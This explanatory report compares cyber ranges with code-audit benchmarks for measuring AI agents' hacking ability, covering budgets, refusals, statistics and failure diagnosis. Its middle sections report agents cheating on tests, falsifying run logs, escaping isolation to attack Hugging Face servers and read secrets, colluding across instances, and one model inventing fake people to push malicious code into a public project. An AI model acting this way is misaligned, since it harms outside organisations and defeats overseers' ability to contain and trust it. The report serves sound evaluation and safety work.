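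### Budgets, refusals and safeguards

A step limit hurts agents that issue many small commands, while a time limit hurts slow models. An agent has to average no more than 14.4 seconds per step, including scan time, to use all 500 steps of an AgentCyberRange network attack within two hours. The published prompt includes the step limit but not the time limit, so an agent may plan for more time than it has.

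AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit is also short for a hardened range. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but its fastest run took more than five hours, so it would have scored zero under that limit.

Token budgets can also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, this estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times that many.

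AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes both models' measured ability and their apparent rate of progress. If newer models make better use of long runs, a small fixed budget will hide a growing share of their improvement.

Testers can get results for several budgets from the same runs by recording when each agent reaches each milestone. Liu and colleagues, for example, plot their scores against the number of steps. The results for smaller budgets are only approximate, because an agent told it has 500 steps may use the first 100 differently from one told it has only 100.

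**Refusals.** Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The model had 24 runs at each of the three hint levels, or 72 in total. If all 12 refusals came at the hardest level, counting them as failures would halve its score there, from 15% to about 7.5%. If they were spread evenly over the levels, the score would fall to about 12.5%. (Both figures are rough, since some networks have more targets than others.)

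RangeBench, by contrast, counts refusals as failures. This is reasonable for estimating what an ordinary user could get a model to do, while excluding refusals gives a better idea of what the model is able to do. Neither rule accounts for an attacker who rewords the request and tries again. Testers should publish the number of refusals separately so that readers can calculate the score either way.

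**Safeguards.** Evaluators can also measure ability without refusals by switching off a model's safeguards. OpenAI says its published exploitation results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access it gives approved security users, rather than the default version. Such results are useful for judging how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed or somebody stole it.

### What to do about unintended routes

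When a model takes a shortcut, the run isn't evidence that it has the skills it bypassed. But real attackers also look for shortcuts, and finding one that the builders missed takes skill too. Discarding such a run would be a mistake, as would dismissing the Zero Energy results because of the misconfigured router.

Some unintended routes go outside the range. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, when the attacker couldn't reach its intended targets, it turned to the platform hosting the range and to the defender's machine. Agents also retrieved published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 flags as legitimate, the same number they credit to Claude Opus 4.6 in the larger Hack The Box lab. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced the problem.

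AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal by breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates are probably higher, because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some attempts. The more capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them.

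Asking the models about their cheating afterwards doesn't work well, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the records of runs before it publishes a capability result, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

This check depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the ExploitGym runs at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. Testers should therefore keep the logs where agents can't change them. AgentCyberRange records its runs through a program inside the agent's own container, and a capable enough agent might be able to tamper with that program.

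The following procedure would preserve most of the information in an unintended success:

1. Before the first run, write down which machines, methods and outside sources the agent may use, and include these rules in the prompt.
2. Read the record of every successful run, and use a monitor to search the failed ones for rule-breaking.
3. If the agent broke the rules, give no credit for the success, but report the attempt. If it reached a real system, stop the test and treat it as a security incident.
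4. If the agent stayed within the rules and replaced one step with an equally demanding one, give full credit.
5. If it stayed within the rules but skipped a step, count the objective as reached, and don't count the run as evidence of the skill it skipped.
6. Close the shortcut and run the same model again, keeping both sets of results.

Suppose an agent attacks the ordering company ten times. It follows the planned route in four runs, uses the shop shortcut in two, finds the marker on the verifier's machine in one, and fails in three. A verifier that checks only the marker would report 70%. A better account is that the agent reached the objective within the rules in 60% of runs, including the 40% in which it broke the gateway, and cheated in 10%.

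The cheating run is hard to classify because the agent might have succeeded honestly if it had kept trying. Excluding that run would raise the first two figures to 67% and 44%, so testers should say whether they exclude such runs.

### When agents reach real organisations

An agent that ignores the limits of a test becomes dangerous if it can reach real systems. This happened several times in the summer of 2026.

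**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** The ExploitGym runs in July led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says the agents had no direct internet access but got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability they found in a shared service for installing software. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through the same service, and about 700 joined the attack.

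Many of these agents had impossible tasks because OpenAI had assigned them a flaw that couldn't be exploited. They already knew how to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

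Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the intrusion, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its network controls and monitoring. It also shut down the internal research model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also lists regular automated security testing among the changes.

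OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents had been running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found attempts to compromise infrastructure can become more than 100 times rarer when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but testers often remove those protections on purpose.

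OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, AISI found in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model's good conduct in one test is therefore a poor reason to relax the isolation in another.

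In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the range had an open internet connection by design, and AISI had no monitoring that could stop an agent's actions as they happened. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of these, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

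One agent also left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the range between runs doesn't remove what an agent has left on the internet, so the later runs were no longer independent of the earlier ones. This is a problem for measurement as well as safety.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its ranges, as well as checks that the intended route works.

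Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

Impossible tasks seem to make such behaviour more likely. Besides the ExploitGym case, some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the range without leaving its scope. In an earlier AISI test that was impossible by accident, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. But some agents in the later incident misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossibility doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

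This is a particular concern for ranges with no planted route, whose builders can't guarantee that a solution exists. AISI gave agents on Zero Energy no internet access, which seems the right choice for any such range.

There is some disagreement about how far isolation can solve the problem. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI says that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix but may not be easy. Both are probably right, but testers can disconnect the network and usually can't retrain the model.

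Isolation from the internet makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers can restore some realism by providing local copies of tools and manuals, or by allowing connections only to approved sites and recording what the agent retrieves. AgentCyberRange lets agents install additional software during a run. The service that OpenAI's agents exploited was also there to let them install software, so even a connection this limited needs its own security testing.

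## Ranges compared with code-audit benchmarks: cost, statistics and diagnosis

A range needs an isolated network, a verifier and people to read the records of its runs. A code-audit benchmark needs less of each, so testers should have a good reason for building a range. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| | Code-audit benchmark | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Building effort | Low per task, because software can turn old bug records into tasks | Five months for Zero Energy, but minutes per network when software combines known flaws |
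| Cost per run | Minutes to a few hours of work on one program | An hour to more than two days, with a median of $168 or $429 on Zero Energy |
| Independent tasks | Hundreds, sometimes over a thousand | One in Zero Energy, 8 in AgentCyberRange, 287 chains in RangeBench |
| Repeatability | High | Lower, especially with active defenders |
| Diagnosis of failure | Fairly easy, because each task tests one or two skills | Hard from the score alone, but testers can supply a missing piece and rerun |
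| Resistance to memorisation | Weak if the flaws are public | Better if the network is private, though its software ages |
| Closeness to a real attack | Close for finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software | Close for moving through a network, less so if nobody defends it |

### Building and running costs

Experts have traditionally scripted each range by hand, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as slow and costly. Automated construction is much faster. Jiang and colleagues report that RangeFactory, the system that joins packaged vulnerabilities into networks, took an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate range and attempt the whole attack once. The total running time for all 1,840 candidates was about 497 hours, or 26 minutes for each range that passed and 1 hour 44 minutes for each distinct chain. These figures exclude the time spent preparing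 the vulnerabilities and retrying failed attacks.

The quality was good by the researchers' own standards, with the vulnerability still having its original effect in 146 of 150 accepted ranges they audited. But automation at this speed has drawbacks, as all the vulnerabilities were already public and every network follows one of five three-layer designs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* also covers ARCeR, a system that builds ranges from written descriptions, and concludes that people still need to check how closely automatically generated ranges resemble real attacks.

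Testers can also avoid building a network. SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with known routes on its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. Or testers can use a network that already exists. AISI used several models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform, and one of them found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. But an organisation should repair a real weakness once it knows about it, so the same network can't serve as a stable test for years.

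A full code-audit benchmark may cost more to run than a test on a range, which weakens the running-cost argument for code audits. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports average costs of $4.88 and $3.57 for the two AI teams in a series of short attack-and-defence contests. At $4 each, CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would cost about $6,000, though the actual price per task may be higher or lower. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. A range is expensive mainly because of the people who build, host and supervise it.

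Repeating either kind of test exactly requires good records. Liu and colleagues list the version of every scaffold they used and the model it ran with. They give a snapshot dated 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5, but only a name for Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.7-Max. A name may not be enough to repeat the test if the provider later changes the model it refers to.

### How much a few runs can tell us

Ranges usually produce few results, so testers need to know how far the measured success rate might be from the model's true rate. A 95% confidence interval gives plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

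The simplest formula for such an interval fails badly with small samples. For twelve successes in twelve runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *x* successes in *n* runs, *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When every run succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For twelve runs, this is 12/15.84, or about 76%.

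| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76 to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCyber: 86 of 226 | 38% | 32 to 45% |
| GLM-5.3, CyberGym: 85.3% of 1,507 | 85% | 83 to 87% |

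The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, their success counts would still differ by at least three about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

CyberGym's large sample gives it a much narrower interval, but that interval covers only the error from testing a limited number of tasks, not errors in scoring. When Ding and Wu counted only the inputs that hit the intended flaw, GLM-5.3's score fell to 78.8%, well outside the interval.

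### Twelve runs on one network

The interval for Zero Energy suggests that if AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra many more times on the same network, the model would succeed at least three-quarters of the time. We can't conclude the same about hardened networks in general, because all twelve runs were on one network with its own particular mistakes.

Suppose a model's average success rate across all hardened networks is 60%, and its rates on individual networks vary around this average with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If testers choose *m* networks at random and run the model *k* times on each, the variance of their estimate is

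0.09/*m* + 0.15/(*mk*)

The 0.09 is the variance between networks (0.3²). The 0.15 is the variance between runs on the same network, which is the total variance (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) minus 0.09. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 runs on one network | 32 points |
| 100 runs on one network | 30 points |
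| 3 runs on each of 4 networks | 19 points |
| 1 run on each of 12 networks | 14 points |

Adding 88 runs on the same network barely reduces the error, while spreading the original twelve runs over twelve networks more than halves it. But another run on Zero Energy costs at most a few hundred dollars on average, and building eleven more networks at the same pace would take 55 months of work. Testers therefore have a strong incentive to repeat runs on one network, even though this produces less useful evidence.

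RangeBench does better, but its 1,148 ranges aren't independent. Each chain appears in four sizes of network, and a model that can't exploit one of the chain's vulnerabilities will probably fail in all four. Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the ranges when it had the most help. The margin of error on that result is about 6 points if each chain is counted only once, compared with about 3 if all the ranges are treated as independent. The 6-point margin applies only to networks with the same five designs.

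A hundred small code-audit tasks have the opposite weakness, in that they all test roughly the same skill. If a model solves 85 of them, the interval for its success rate is 77 to 91%, and because the tasks involve a hundred different flaws, the result is good evidence about other flaws of the same kind. But adding a thousand more tasks would narrow the interval without showing whether the model would notice a useful password on a server it had just taken over.

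AISI has published two tools that help testers make better use of their results. HiBayES is a statistical framework that accounts for the structure of an evaluation, which matters when many runs share a task. Optstop continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Both tools can save money or prevent overconfidence, but neither can make up for having too few networks.

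### Finding out why an agent failed

Suppose three agents each complete the attack on the ordering company in only 6% of runs. The scores alone don't show whether the agents have different weaknesses. Testers can find out by supplying different pieces of the attack, one at a time, and comparing the results.

Assume that each agent picks out the gateway as a target in 80% of runs, or 90% with a map of the network. Four tasks remain:

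1. Find the gateway's flaw.
2. Exploit it to get a customer account.
3. Take over the orders service.
4. Find the stored credential and use it to read the marker.

Each agent succeeds at three of these tasks 90% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time. The first agent is weak at finding the flaw, the second at taking over the orders service, and the third at collecting the credential. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following success rates.

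| What the testers supply | Weak at finding the flaw | Weak at taking over the service | Weak at collecting the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's address only | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Topology | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| The gateway's flaw and its location | 73% | 8% | 8% |
| A customer account | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| The database credential | 6% | 6% | 58% |
| Control of the orders service | 90% | 90% | 10% |

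Each agent's weakness can be seen from the kind of help that improves its results. An agent that can't find the flaw improves greatly when testers describe it. Giving the credential to an agent that takes over machines without searching them also improves its results. The credential barely helps the other two agents, because they rarely get far enough to have a connection to the database.

Twenty runs per row would be enough to find a large effect: one success in 20 gives an interval of 1 to 24%, and 15 in 20 gives 53 to 89%. But detecting the effect of the topology here would mean distinguishing 6% from 7%, which would take more than 10,000 runs under each condition and is unaffordable.

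Supplying a piece also saves time, so an agent that starts with an account has more of its budget left for the later steps. Testers can correct for this by reducing the budget by the amount that successful runs normally use to get the account. A hint can also reveal more than testers intend. For example, an agent that receives a database credential learns that there is a database worth reaching. If an agent has two serious weaknesses, fixing one may change nothing, so testers should also supply pieces in combination.

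RangeBench provides real results of this kind, with agents given one of three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent gets an entry address and the objective. The middle level adds the network topology, and the highest also adds the target services, their published vulnerabilities and any credentials the attack requires. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack.

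| Model | Address and objective | Topology added | Services, vulnerabilities and credentials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The topology helped all four models by 2 to 5 points. It seemed to make no difference in AgentCyberRange, but an effect of this size would have been too small to see there with about 41 targets and three runs. The ranges also differ in other ways. Kimi K3 completed nearly a third more attacks with the topology, so providing it may be more useful than the AgentCyberRange result suggested.

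The jump at the highest level is much larger but harder to interpret, because that level supplies the services, the vulnerabilities and the credentials all at once. Supplying them separately would show which of them matters. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise a published vulnerability once it knows the name.

The extra information helped Kimi K3 both reach the first target and complete the attack from there. In a separate collection of its attacks with more detailed records, 53.7% of runs at the lowest level of information didn't reach the first target, compared with 26.3% at the highest. Among the runs that did reach it, the share that finished the attack rose from 33% to 76%.

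The US Department of Energy describes a similar method in Stormbreaker, a system for evaluating AI in settings such as power utilities. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Both methods would work well in a range, because builders can easily add a decoy, a zone or a hint.

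### Which test fits which decision

The clearest official standard for these tests is OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the two alternative conditions described earlier, which we call the zero-day condition (exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help) and the end-to-end condition (attacking a hardened target with a new strategy, given only a general goal).

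Strong evidence for either condition is enough to classify a model as Critical, but a developer needs evidence against both to conclude that it isn't. A company that ran only code audits could therefore detect a Critical model but never rule one out, because a model that scores poorly on vulnerability discovery might still be able to attack a network through stolen passwords and misconfigurations.

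SiliconANGLE noted in August that OpenAI hadn't specified which condition Astra might meet. In September, OpenAI's summary of its finding closely followed the wording of the zero-day condition, and the evidence it listed also fits that condition. ExploitBench and the newer set of V8 vulnerabilities mainly test exploitation of known flaws, although Astra also found two zero-days during those tests. In the expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user to full control.

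The expert-led tests are by far the most relevant, because the targets were real and protected and the flaws were new. The evidence is weakest for the word "many", because a browser and an operating system are only two systems, though both are very widely used. Irregular adds a database and a mobile device, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the claim about hardened systems depends mostly on OpenAI's own tests. The evidence seems strong enough for a precautionary decision, but it doesn't precisely demonstrate that the definition is met.

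OpenAI's post doesn't mention testing on a network. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to the end-to-end condition, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. But Irregular derives those scenarios from real intrusions, so success doesn't require a new strategy.

The best public evidence on the end-to-end condition came three months later, from Zero Energy. It had no planted route, so it fits the requirement for a new strategy well. It fits "end-to-end" less well because the agents started with access to internal services, but AISI's planned test from outside the network would address this directly.

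Other decisions need different evidence. Browser maintainers who want to know how fast they must fix bugs should look at discovery and exploitation results for browsers. A company reviewing its network defences will learn more from ranges, preferably with and without defenders. A government worried about criminals using AI as an assistant needs tests in which people attack with and without a model's help. Zero Energy doesn't provide that evidence because, as Help Net Security notes, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

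### How evaluators combine the tests

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles. It moved towards its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). It kept the short tasks, however. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview combined The Last Ones with expert-level puzzles, and the model solved 73% of the puzzles, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

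Irregular combines three suites, and its results show why that is useful. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success on short network-attack challenges rose only from 94% to 100%, because there was little room for improvement, while success on the longer scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Only the short challenges could show that the ability to evade detection hardly changed (51% and 52%).

Code-audit and range results sometimes come from different organisations. Kimi's developer reports CyberGym results, for example, while AISI and its American counterpart ran Kimi K3 on a range. This makes sense when a developer has no ranges of its own, but the two sets of results may then involve different versions, scaffolds and budgets.

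Different tests can also show different amounts of progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, says Irregular's results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, both models succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time. Once models reach a 100% success rate on a range, time and cost may be the only measures that still distinguish them.

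### Can code audits replace most range testing?

There is a good case for relying mainly on code audits and similar tests on real software. A model that finds a flaw in a popular browser has found a way to attack millions of real computers, whereas an attack route through a fictional company's network threatens nobody. Vendors can fix the flaws these tests uncover. Testers can cover hundreds of different problems, check most answers automatically, and rerun everything for each new model. They can also use a single disconnected machine, with less risk that an agent will reach somebody else's network.

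This case has become stronger in one respect. The Astra models completed every uninterrupted run on AISI's hardest range, while neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges. If moving through a network is no longer the main obstacle for the best models, we may learn more about the next ones from tests of discovery.

Ranges are useful because we don't know how to predict success at a complete attack from success at its parts. Success in a long chain is very sensitive to reliability at each step. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 independent steps 90% of the time completes the chain in 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. A modest improvement on short tasks can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Something like this may have happened between GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.3% on ExploitGym, and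 GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.4%. Nobody could have predicted from those scores that, on Zero Energy, Sol would always fail and Astra would always succeed when its run wasn't interrupted.

Ranges also cover weaknesses that don't appear in a program's source code. The five-step chain in AISI's research platform came from a misconfiguration, and most of the successful attacks in the NCSC's annual review used familiar weaknesses. A model could become much better at exploiting careless administration without its code-audit scores changing.

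The case for ranges seems stronger when the question is whether a model can carry out an attack by itself, because a wrong prediction could have very serious consequences. Code audits are better for tracking progress from one model to the next and for showing when a range test is due. But they can't settle that question unless someone shows that their scores predict results on ranges. That would require testing many models on both, and so far very few have public results on the same range and the same code-audit benchmark.

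Testers who do invest in ranges should generally build several different networks rather than one large one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models, which will help to compare developers but will reveal little about how models perform on other networks. Results from a dozen modest networks would be much easier to generalise than results from a dozen more runs on Zero Energy. Automated tools could set up most of the machines and connections, so that experts could focus on planting one new flaw in each network and checking that an outsider can find it.
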